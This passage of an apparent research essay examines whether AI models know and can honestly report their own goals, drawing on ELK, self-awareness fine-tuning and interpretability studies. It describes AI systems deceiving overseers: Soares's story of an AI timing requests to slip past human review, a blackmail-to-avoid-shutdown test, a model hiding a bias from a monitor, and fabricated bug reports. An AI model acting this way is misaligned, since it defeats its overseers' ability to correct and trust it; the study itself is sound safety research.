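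This reply defends only part of the view. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* also gives a counterexample to every version with just two levels of goodness, and this counterexample does not need Lewis's assumption. One version that survives is John Broome's. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), he argued that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness, and that followers and opponents of Hume should both accept this.

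Other replies change the decision theory. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggests that his opponents could escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which values an action for what it would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) finds only one formulation of causal decision theory in which Lewis's original arguments cannot be stated, and he rejects it on other grounds.

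Broome's proposal is the most relevant to ELK because expected goodness has the same form as the choice rule for the vault systems, with goodness in place of the score $U$. In some systems, the numbers for goodness could be beliefs. For example, an assistant that is unsure what its user wants might keep an estimate and revise it when the user complains, and a reporter could elicit that estimate like any other belief. But the assistant's tendency to do what the user wants is not part of the estimate. In the vault systems, $U$ is fixed and no footage would change it, so it does not respond to evidence as beliefs do, although someone could still call it a belief about the good.

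Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's argument in another way, by letting the meaning of $\mathring{A}$ depend on the agent's current beliefs and desires. $\mathring{A}$ can then become a different proposition when the agent learns something, so the equation can continue to hold. Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy, because some proposition will nearly always have the right probability, and nothing makes it the proposition that $A$ is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics make "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. But if "$A$ is good" means something like "$A$ is good by my present standards", then believing it means believing something about oneself. A system would need to know its own standards before anyone could elicit them, and the original question was whether it does know them.

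Even if some form of the equation is correct, it describes only rational agents. People often want things that they believe are bad, and nothing guarantees that a trained network will be more consistent. The network may also represent someone else's idea of good rather than its own. The system that tampers could accurately believe that its owner would call tampering bad, and that belief would have no effect on its score.

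### The ELK report's tests for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues informally test for knowledge using seven features that together strongly suggest a system gave one answer while knowing a better one. Their usual kind of example, a system that predicts fake footage and says the diamond is still there, has all seven. Now suppose someone asks the tampering system what it is trying to do, and it answers "keep the diamond safe" when the better answer is "keep the diamond on camera".

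| Feature | Question about the system's goal |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the world | Strained |
| The two answers are very different | Passes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Passes unless the system hides its goal |
| The system understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly where people can judge correctly | Passes for instructed goals |
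| The best behaviour in training depends on the fact | Strained |
| Something in the computation is correlated with the fact, and the correlation lowers the loss | Strained if the goal never changes |
| On this particular input, that correlation makes the output do better than it would if the other answer were right | Strained |

A capable language model can predict how people use the word "trying". The two answers describe very different aims. The system's scoring function is as real as the diamond, but people can disagree about whether computing it counts as "trying".

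The tests that involve training loss raise a different problem. A predictor that is wrong about the camera will predict the wrong footage, so its best output depends on what has happened to the camera. But a system's best output in training usually does not depend on its own goal, because the same behaviour gets the same reward whatever the reason for it. Exceptions include systems that do better in training if they can predict their own later actions or hide their goals.

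Correlation also requires variation. A diamond can be in the vault in one training example and gone in the next, so researchers can check whether something in the network changes with it. They can't do this for a goal that is the same in every example. An instructed goal is easier to detect this way because it changes with the prompt, and a model that fails to keep track of it will perform badly. The test for a particular input is also harder to apply to goals. Footage that shows a diamond is a good prediction if the camera has been blinded and a bad one if the camera is working and the pedestal is empty, but if the system tampers, the footage, the human rating and the loss are the same whichever goal led it to do so.

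Christiano and colleagues say that these features are not necessary for knowledge, so a system could know its goal even where the tests are hard to apply. The difficulty is in showing that a reporter has misreported that goal. ARC develops its proposals through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter's answer was unambiguously wrong and that the system knew it. A false answer about a goal would rarely meet both conditions, so a builder could win with a method that is no use for finding goals.

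Christiano and colleagues accept a related gap in narrow elicitation, which would not distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons humans can't understand. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a person who saw it decides to spend their time making paperclips. An honest answer about why the person changed their mind might be that it happened by chance, which leaves out that the marketer intended it.

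### Whose goal the reporter finds

A reporter that could read every goal represented anywhere in a network would probably find many. A system that guards a diamond has to represent what thieves and the diamond's owner want. A language model represents the aims of its user and, when it writes a story, the aims of each character. The reporter would still have to identify which of these goals, if any, determines what the system itself does.

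Training a reporter on easy cases could teach it to read the wrong representation in the network. In those cases the system does what its owner wants, so a reporter that always reads out the owner's goal is always right. It would keep giving that answer after the system had begun to pursue something else. This reporter accurately translates what it reads, but it reads the representation of the owner's goal instead of the system's own. It is not a human simulator, because it does not work out what a person would conclude from the footage. A method that reliably prevented human simulation might therefore not prevent this error.

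Experimenters can't identify the system's own goal just by changing each represented goal and seeing whether the system acts differently, because changing its representation of the thief's goal would also change how it acts. If the system comes to believe that the thief is after a painting in the next room, it may stop guarding the diamond, though its own goal has not changed. In the choice rule, the thief's goal affects $P(o \mid a)$, the predicted results of each action, while the system's own goal is in $U$. The experimenters would need to find a change that alters how the system ranks the predicted results without altering the predictions. This is feasible when a separate search scores the predictions. In a network trained directly on reward, there may be no clear boundary between predicting results and ranking them.

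The goal may also be spread across several parts of the network. If parts with different aims jointly determine what the system does, a reporter might learn to read only the part that usually prevails. Similarly, someone could predict a closely divided legislature's votes for years from the opinions of one swing member, until an election changed the balance.

A network may not explicitly represent some of its goals, and a reporter would have to infer those from what the network does represent. Such inference is often legitimate, as when people watching a film work out that several hours have passed between two scenes. But a student who has skipped half of a novel can also infer enough of the plot to write a plausible report. A reporter could similarly guess that the system is trying to help its user, and that guess would nearly always look right in training.

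## Whether AI models know their own goals

Whether a model knows its goal depends largely on how it acquired that goal. Someone may have stated it in the prompt, or training may have given the model a disposition that nobody described to it. The model may also have no such goal yet, and would acquire one only in a situation it has not encountered.

A goal stated in the prompt is the easy case, because the model can read it. Models can also represent an instruction internally without showing it in what they write. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. When they decoded its internal activity partway through the word "crookedly", they found "orange" and words for the mental task itself, such as "imagine" and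 "focused". The doubt about premise 2 (that a system knows its goal) therefore mostly concerns unstated goals.

### Dispositions that nobody described to the model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models fine-tuned only on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour, even though nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

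They did this in several settings. In one, the model learns from examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In another, it learns to write insecure software, such as C code that leaks memory. A third is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word. The model wins if it never says the word itself, the other player does, and that player can't work out afterwards what the word was.

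Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these three experiments on openly available models to find out how little training is enough and what it changes inside the network. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, fine-tuned to make risky choices, to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and guess how it had been trained to choose between lotteries. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned to write insecure code, whether its code was secure. They asked Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, fine-tuned to play the game, to pick from a list of ten the word it was trying to make the user say, give a dictionary definition of it, or name a film with the word in its title.

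The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour. The secret word was "ring" in one version of the game and "spring" in the other.

| Behaviour | Fine-tuning across all layers | Minimal fine-tuning of one layer | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

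The game is the closest of these to a goal in the ordinary sense, because the model is trying to make a particular event happen. The models describe themselves least accurately in the game, though they still do far better than they would by picking one of ten words at random. The one-layer scores slightly overstate how well the method works, since they come from whichever layer worked best.

The minimal fine-tuning uses a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected layer computes

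$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 and the smallest possible $r$, which is 1, that means 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A correction that small, to one matrix in one layer, was enough to change both what the model did and what it said about itself.

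Bozoukov and colleagues found that an even simpler change worked about as well. They left all the weights unchanged and trained a single fixed vector that made the model produce the example behaviour when added to its internal activity. The last column of the table shows how the model then described itself. They got similar results, from 0.53 to 1.00, with a vector extracted by comparing the fine-tuned model's activity with the original's. Wang, Engels and colleagues had already found the same for risky choices.

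This suggests that the model could describe itself accurately without introspection. Fine-tuning may shift all of its behavior slightly towards risk, including its choice between the words "risk" and "safety". Similarly, someone who grew up around casinos might call himself a gambler because the word appeals to him. His answer would be correct and have the same cause as his gambling, even though he had never thought back over his bets.

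That may be good enough for someone who only wants accurate answers. The informal tests in the ELK report check whether something in the computation is correlated with the fact, and don't involve introspection. But the self-report is reliable only while the same cause produces both the behaviour and the description. If later training taught the gambling model to call itself cautious but didn't train its choices between lotteries, it might keep gambling despite its new description.

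The experiments also give no sign of a general faculty of self-knowledge that a reporter could read. Bozoukov and colleagues trained two copies of the Qwen model, one on risky choices and one on insecure code, and compared the vectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.27 and 0.19. With the risk vectors added, the model gave the self-aware answer about its code at most 22% of the time. Removing from each vector the part it shared with the other domain's vectors made almost no difference. The team suggests that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for each context. A model's accurate description of its own risk-taking is therefore little reason to trust what it says about its code.

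### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might also describe itself correctly because it knows what models like it usually do. One way to test for this is to train a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the second model still predicts that behaviour less well than the first does, the first seems to be drawing on something that isn't in the record.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. Their confidence was also well calibrated, so predictions they made with 70% confidence came true about 70% of the time. When the researchers changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself changed as well.

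The comparison alone is not decisive, because the outsider might have been worse at the task. The updated predictions are harder to explain that way. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour. These results fit the idea that whatever produces the behaviour also contributes to the prediction, much as one vector seems to drive both in the later fine-tuning experiments. Binder and colleagues left more complex scenarios to future work, and their models are now two years old.

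A model that can predict its own behavior doesn't necessarily know its goal, either. As with the vault systems that gave the camera image different weights, models with different goals can make the same correct prediction about themselves.

### Which contents a model can put into words

A model can describe some of what it represents when asked, but it also uses some representations that it can't describe. Anthropic's lay summary of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to the difference between a plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, and the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture while they read. If a model's goal is of the second kind, asking the model about it may not reveal it.

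Gurnee and colleagues looked for the contents that a model is ready to talk about. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, and the activity in the last layer determines the next word. The team measured how a small change in activity at an earlier layer affects the last layer, at that point in the text and at every later point, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

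$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to words the way the model does at its last layer gives a ranked list of the words that the activity disposes the model to say. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, not only what it is about to say in this one. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens and the contents it finds the J-space.

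To test whether these contents determine what the model reports, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They then split fuller representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside. Swapping the part inside brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

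Most of what the model represents about a concept plays no direct part in what it says about the concept, but the model still uses information that its reports do not draw on. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

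An experiment with line lengths shows the separation more clearly. The model can continue a text and break its lines at about the right column, which requires counting characters. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and an intervention to change any count in the forties there to one in the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". The same intervention now changed the answer to "65". A model's behaviour can therefore depend on one representation of a fact while its self-report depends on another, and an intervention on the second can make the report false without changing the behaviour.

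The same could happen with goals. If training has made a disposition as automatic as line-breaking, the model might act on it without using anything it can describe. A question might bring the disposition into the J-space, as it did with the character count. But the count is a simple fact about the text that the model can work out again when asked, and nobody has shown that a question can retrieve such a disposition in the same way.

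A model seems most likely to be able to report represented goals that guide flexible planning, and least likely to be able to report practised dispositional goals. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" before the second line began. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the words before it. The J-space also contained the unstated intermediate steps of many factual inferences. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from eight to six, and swaps of this kind succeeded 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

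Gurnee and colleagues saw traces of implanted goals, even on ordinary requests, in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. But they do not think that watching the J-space is enough. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, and the lens can miss a plan whose central idea has no single-word name. The lens also shows words without showing how they fit together. If it listed "owner", "shutdown" and "prevent", a reader could not tell from the list whether the model wanted to prevent the shutdown or expected its owner to.

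These limits apply to self-reports more than to ELK as Christiano and colleagues defined it, because their reporter reads the predictor's internal computation, including the parts that the model cannot describe. By their informal tests, a model that breaks lines in the right place knows how long the lines are, since part of its computation tracks the length and helps it predict the text. An ideal reporter would use that part of the computation to answer questions about line length. A reporter could therefore state a goal that the model itself cannot, provided that the model represents the goal and someone has managed to train such a reporter.

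### Reasons that do not match the causes

A model asked about its goals will often give reasons for what it did. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that such reasons can easily come after the fact. They gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, and recorded which it preferred. Then they wrote the opening of its answer so that it chose the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, and a reader would take its argument for the reason behind a choice the researchers had made.

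The model did not simply go along with whatever the researchers wrote. When they started its answer with a factual error, or with a preference that obviously didn't fit the person it was about, the model defended the statement only 3% of the time. Immediately after the choice it had not made, the word "BUT" showed up strongly in the J-space, although the model almost never raised an objection in its answer. The model may have been arguing for an assigned position, as a debater does, so this need not be self-deception. Either way, the stated reason was a poor guide to the model's preference, and the internal activity was a better one.

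A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. In a test given to several AI models, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When researchers removed the components for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's internal activity, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

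In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Its ethical reasons evidently explain much of its refusal, but its belief that nobody would really be harmed explains some of it too. The intervention could have disturbed its reasoning in other ways, so the 7% is not a good estimate of what it would do in a real situation. Still, if someone had asked the unaltered model whether it would ever blackmail a person to avoid being shut down, "no" would have agreed with everything it had done in the test. It could have given that answer sincerely without knowing how it would act once it believed the threat was real.

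### Aims that have not yet arisen

A system cannot report an aim it doesn't have yet. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI could come to deceive people without any earlier deceptive thought that anyone could find. He was responding to researchers who hoped that training AI systems not to be deceptive would be enough. He makes his argument through a story whose details he calls unlikely.

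An AI is designing experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it now cuts off any thought that resembles deceiving them, including thoughts about how they review its work. It prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what could go wrong. In the past, longer instructions have led to disproportionately longer delays, because people read them first and often reject the longest ones. But the developers kept the rejected cases out of the AI's memory so that it wouldn't learn to avoid interruption. It sees only the pattern of delays, and infers from it a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.

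The AI treats this as an ordinary obstacle. It looks for features of the instructions that predict delays, but its thoughts keep stopping because they come too close to the subject of human review. A part of the system that monitors its reasoning notices the stoppages and translates the problem into an abstract form, a method that has worked on other problems. The laboratory becomes a graph in which some nodes represent the operators and some weights represent how carefully each one checks. The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The AI's training against deceptive thoughts has no effect here because it never covered graphs.

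Each step in this story is a useful problem-solving habit, and the developers could not train those habits away without making the AI much less capable. Soares traces the problem to a fact about the world, that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's immediate objective. A capable problem-solver tends to find and use such facts by whatever route is available. If the developers had asked the AI at the start whether it meant to deceive them, it would have truthfully said no. The story thus shows how a system could come to fit the complaint in the LessWrong exchange that honesty does not reveal thoughts a system has not had.

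The best reply, where ELK is concerned, is that although the deception in the story emerges from harmless-looking steps, the AI still has plenty of relevant knowledge to elicit. Before it sends anything, it has represented the operators, how carefully each of them checks, and a schedule that gets the instructions past them. The developers might learn nothing by asking whether it intends to deceive, but they could ask whether this schedule makes a careful review less likely. A direct translator that could read the graph would answer yes.

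The later findings about the J-space give this reply some support. The AI in Soares's story deceives people by combining general methods in a new way, which is the kind of flexible reasoning that depends on the J-space in Claude models. Practised habits that bypass the J-space are a different danger. But the AI in the story reasons about nodes and weights, so a lens that lists words might show "graph" and "path" and nothing about people. The reporter would have to recognise the operators in a description of nodes and weights, which is the translation problem that ELK started from.

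Soares mentions two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose objectives deception would not serve, so that it could consider the question freely and decide not to deceive them. Or they could understand its thinking well enough to keep it from ever working out that deception would help. He thinks people who expect honesty training to work are relying on the second solution, which would take far more mastery of the AI's workings than they suppose. He adds that success with less capable systems would be weak evidence, since they have fewer abstract routes to the same result.

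A model might also change its view of its goals by thinking about them. An agent that works on long tasks has to check what each subgoal is for, or it will waste effort on steps that no longer help. If it applies the same habit to the user's request, it will consider why it does what users ask. Nobody has written down the answer. Whatever goals it has come from its weights, and neither it nor its developers know exactly what those goals are. To find out, it might imagine situations far from anything in its training, such as having much more power, and consider what it would want then. Its training never tested the conclusions it would reach, but if it has a lasting memory, it could store them, act on them from then on, and even try to stop its later self from revising them.

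In such a case, the model may have had a dispositional goal all along and only now noticed it, in which case premise 2 was false of it before and has become true. Or its dispositions may have fitted several goals equally well until its reflection settled on one, in which case there was no fact to report until then. Either way, an honest report from before the reflection would not have mentioned the goal the model went on to pursue.

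The strongest objection is that understanding a motive is different from changing it. A person can learn that humans evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, decide that the craving serves no purpose now, and still crave sugar. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, and a model that decided it had no good reason to follow them might still do so. This kind of reflection is also verbal and deliberate, so overseers would be more likely to notice it than to notice a practised habit. Any conclusion the model reached about its goals would also be a belief, which is what ELK is supposed to elicit.

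People sometimes act on their conclusions against strong drives, as hunger strikers do, and there is some evidence that what a model would say on reflection affects how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues took partly finished tasks, added a question asking the model to pause and reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical considerations. They trained it only on these reflections and never asked it to reflect in the later tests. One test asked the model for a progress report as an agent that had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Removing the ethics-related components that the training had added to the model's J-space raised the score back to 0.22.

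In that experiment, the researchers chose the reflections and trained the model on them, so the result doesn't show that a model's own thinking would change its goals. But it makes that possibility harder to rule out, and it complicates attempts to train accurate self-reports. If training a model to talk about its aims in a certain way also changes how it acts, developers may end up with a true report of a goal that their training put there. Asking a model about its ultimate aims could also prompt it to reflect on them, which could have a milder version of this effect if the model remembers its conclusions.

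## Which answers can be checked in training

To train a reporter to be honest about goals, or to check whether it already is, people need some models whose goals they know. They have plenty of known answers about the world, such as what happened when a clumsy thief carried the diamond past a working camera. It is less clear what would count as a known answer about a goal, because a model that behaves well might be aiming at what its developers want, at their approval or at high reward, and all of these aims lead to the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances. A simple situation in which the model does the right thing therefore gives people known answers about the vault but very little evidence about why the model acted as it did.

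### Ten thousand scenarios

Suppose the SmartVault's owner collects 10,000 scenarios and asks people whether the diamond is still on the pedestal in each. They confidently label 6,000 and can't tell in the other 4,000. A direct translator and a human simulator both match all 6,000 labels, so the labels don't distinguish between the two reporters.

The labels still rule out many bad reporters. The diamond is there in some scenarios and gone in others, so a reporter that always says "yes" fails, and so does one that has confused the diamond with the lamp above it. Any reporter that passes has to track either where the diamond is or where a person would think it is. But a reporter that is right about the 6,000 may not be honest about the 4,000.

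Now the owner asks the system, in the same 10,000 scenarios, what its goal is. If the goal is stable, the right answer is the same every time, but nobody knows what it is, so the owner has no labels for the transcripts. If the owner guesses and labels every transcript "keep the diamond safe", a reporter can reach zero loss by printing that phrase every time without reading the network.

To get labels that vary, researchers have to vary the goal, which usually means making more models. Suppose they make 40 versions of the system, give each a different known goal, and collect 250 transcripts from each. They have 10,000 transcripts again, but only 40 independent labels. Statisticians face the same problem when they survey many pupils from a few schools. If results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $M$ groups of $m$ results are worth about

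$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Mm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With $\rho = 0$ the researchers would have 10,000. The label is identical in all of a model's transcripts, so $\rho = 1$ and they have 40. The extra transcripts have some use, because they discourage the reporter from tying a goal to the details of one scenario, but they don't add a forty-first goal.

The difference also affects how much we can learn from a test. If a reporter correctly answers 6,000 fresh, independent questions about the vault, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 0.05%. If it correctly names 40 fresh goals, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7%. Both limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test.

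Existing collections of models have this structure. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. They built 682 models in eight categories and wrote many questions and answers for each, but every answer for a given model describes the one behaviour they had chosen for it. One of their tests was AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with only 14 hidden behaviours among them, so the whole test has only 14 different right answers.

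### From easy questions to hard ones

A large supply of easy labels does not guarantee honest answers to hard questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that generalize from easy labelled questions to hard ones, and methods that use no labels and rely on properties such as consistency between answers. The label-free approach had matched training on true labels on two benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), but no method of either kind was reliable on the 2026 tests.

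One difficulty is that a model may represent something else more prominently than the truth. The team gave a model two solutions to a school mathematics problem and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were correct, but nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

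Researchers looking for a language model's goal could easily make a similar mistake and find something else the model represents, such as what its user wants or what AI assistants usually say about themselves. Either could be more prominent than the model's own goal. With few goal labels, researchers would be less likely to notice the mistake.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly every example was of one type. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on an unrelated easy task. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. If most ordinary models have roughly the goals their developers intended, a collection of them would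 be lopsided in the same way, and researchers wouldn't even know which few were the exceptions.

A third test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. The methods' confidence was about as high on the value judgements as on the mathematics. This is a bad sign for eliciting goals, because a model's behaviour might not determine which of several goals it has, and a reporter with the same fault would still name one with confidence. Canavan and colleagues warn that, without labels, such failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

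Facts about the world range gradually from easy to hard to check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses this. A robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. In successive attempts the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the camera. A direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone every time. A human simulator's answer is the same for nine attempts and then changes abruptly, so a penalty on abrupt changes might favour the direct translator. ARC objected that a small change in the predictor's internal state, such as an added "not" in a list of sentences, may correspond to a large change in the world, so a direct translator's answers could change just as abruptly. Still, the proposal has nine cases with known answers leading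 up to the unknown one, and there is no such sequence for a single system with a stable goal.

### Three substitutes for goal labels

Researchers therefore test reports about goals using a goal they stated in the prompt, a goal they trained into the model, or the model's predictions of its own behaviour.

| Substitute | Source of the label | What a right answer shows | What it leaves ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|
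| Instructed goal | The prompt | The reporter can name a goal that someone stated to the model | Goals that nobody stated |
| Implanted goal | The researchers' choice of training data | The reporter can describe something that training was meant to instil | Goals that arise by accident |
| Prediction of behaviour | A run of the model in the situation | The prediction fits what the model does there | Which goal produced the behaviour |

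Goals given in the prompt come closest to the vault's easy cases. Researchers can write a different goal into each of 10,000 prompts and get 10,000 different labels from one model. But a reporter can then score perfectly by copying the goal from the prompt, which would not help it report a goal that came from training.

It can also be unclear whether the model has taken on the goal or is only playing a character who has it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem in labelling examples of deception, because those labels also depend on what a model is trying to do. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility full of classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President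 that all was well, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues told models that they could stop roleplaying, the models almost always went back to their real identity.

But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the team found it very difficult to get a different answer from it. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. So "your goal is to protect the vault" might give a model that goal in one prompt and a role to play in another, but the label would be the same in both cases.

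Labels based on a model's behavior can also be wrong. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which a user claims to be building a bioweapon, asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, and demands a single-letter answer. A wrong letter from a model that knows the right one looks like an attempt to deceive. But Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did this to disrupt the user's plan, so it probably wasn't trying to fool the user.

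Implanted goals avoid copying because the prompt no longer contains the goal. For most of their categories, Shenoy and colleagues instructed a model to show a behaviour, kept the outputs that showed it, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The label describes the behaviour in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The team also tried to remove cues that would reveal the answer, for example by rewriting responses that mentioned the rule the model was following.

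Such a label records what the researchers tried to instil. In one category, where only 6–15% of the training examples showed the behaviour, some models never displayed it in evaluation, so an add-on trained on them learns to report a behaviour that nobody has seen them produce. Shenoy and colleagues trained add-ons on sets that included and excluded these models, found no clear difference, and kept the models in the training set.

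Many of the implanted behaviours are also unlike goals in the ordinary sense. One model mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, and another always recommends the cheapest home. These are dispositional goals at most. Even when a behaviour looks purposeful, knowing how researchers trained it may not reveal its purpose. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been trying to get the bias past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Although the researchers chose every reward, they cannot tell from the behaviour alone which label is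 right.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that researchers could sidestep this by fine-tuning a known belief into a model. In one technique, researchers train the model on documents from a fictional world where some claim is true. The model doesn't always come to believe the claim, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers have to check. They usually do this by asking the model. If they have also trained it to conceal the belief, they have to look for the belief's effects on its behavior.

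Nobody has an implanted label for a change that nobody intended. A company might fine-tune a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and find later that it refuses fewer harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, built labels for such side effects by measuring them. They took 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face and gave them 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, including violence and cyberattacks. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. If $e_c(M)$ is a model's average score in category $c$, the shift for fine-tuned model $M_i$ relative to its base model $M_0$ is

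$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0).$$

For instance, if the base model averaged 1.4 on cyberattacks and the fine-tuned model averaged 2.1, the shift would be +0.7, and a correct self-report would be that the model had become riskier. With 13 categories for each of 213 models, this gives up to 2,769 labels, though labels from the same model are probably not independent.

This method works for accidental changes, which makes it an improvement on labels for implanted behaviours. But its labels measure behaviour, so a shift of +0.7 looks the same whether the model now prefers to help attackers or has just become more compliant with everyone.

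Predictions have the same limitation. Researchers can check any number of predictions like those in Binder and colleagues' experiments by running the model. But as with the vault systems, two models with different goals can make the same correct prediction. More varied situations would narrow the possibilities, but people can check a prediction only if they can stage the situation, and a capable model may recognise a staged opportunity to misbehave. The shortage of labels therefore takes the same form as in the vault, since people have labels only for the cases they can stage.

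Labels can sometimes also come from a model's written reasoning, which may include an explicit aim. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but any aim the model doesn't write down would be labeled as absent. A detector that only detected written mentions of deception would then score perfectly on these labels and still miss a model that deceived people without writing about it.

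### A reporter that infers the goal from behaviour

The human simulator has a counterpart for goals, a reporter that names the goal a sensible person would infer from the system's transcripts. It ignores whatever else is in the network. This reporter is right about a model that pursues the goal stated in its prompt, and about one that steers every conversation towards tidal pools. It is wrong about a system that behaves well because people are watching, since an observer would conclude that the system wants to help.

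Implanted goals can expose a reporter that imitates an observer, because their labels come from inside knowledge rather than from what an observer would conclude. The labels from the trusted operator who tried to fool the other people watching the vault have the same advantage. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' models misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. An observer who saw only conversations without the trigger would find nothing unusual, so a reporter that imitated that observer would be penalized.

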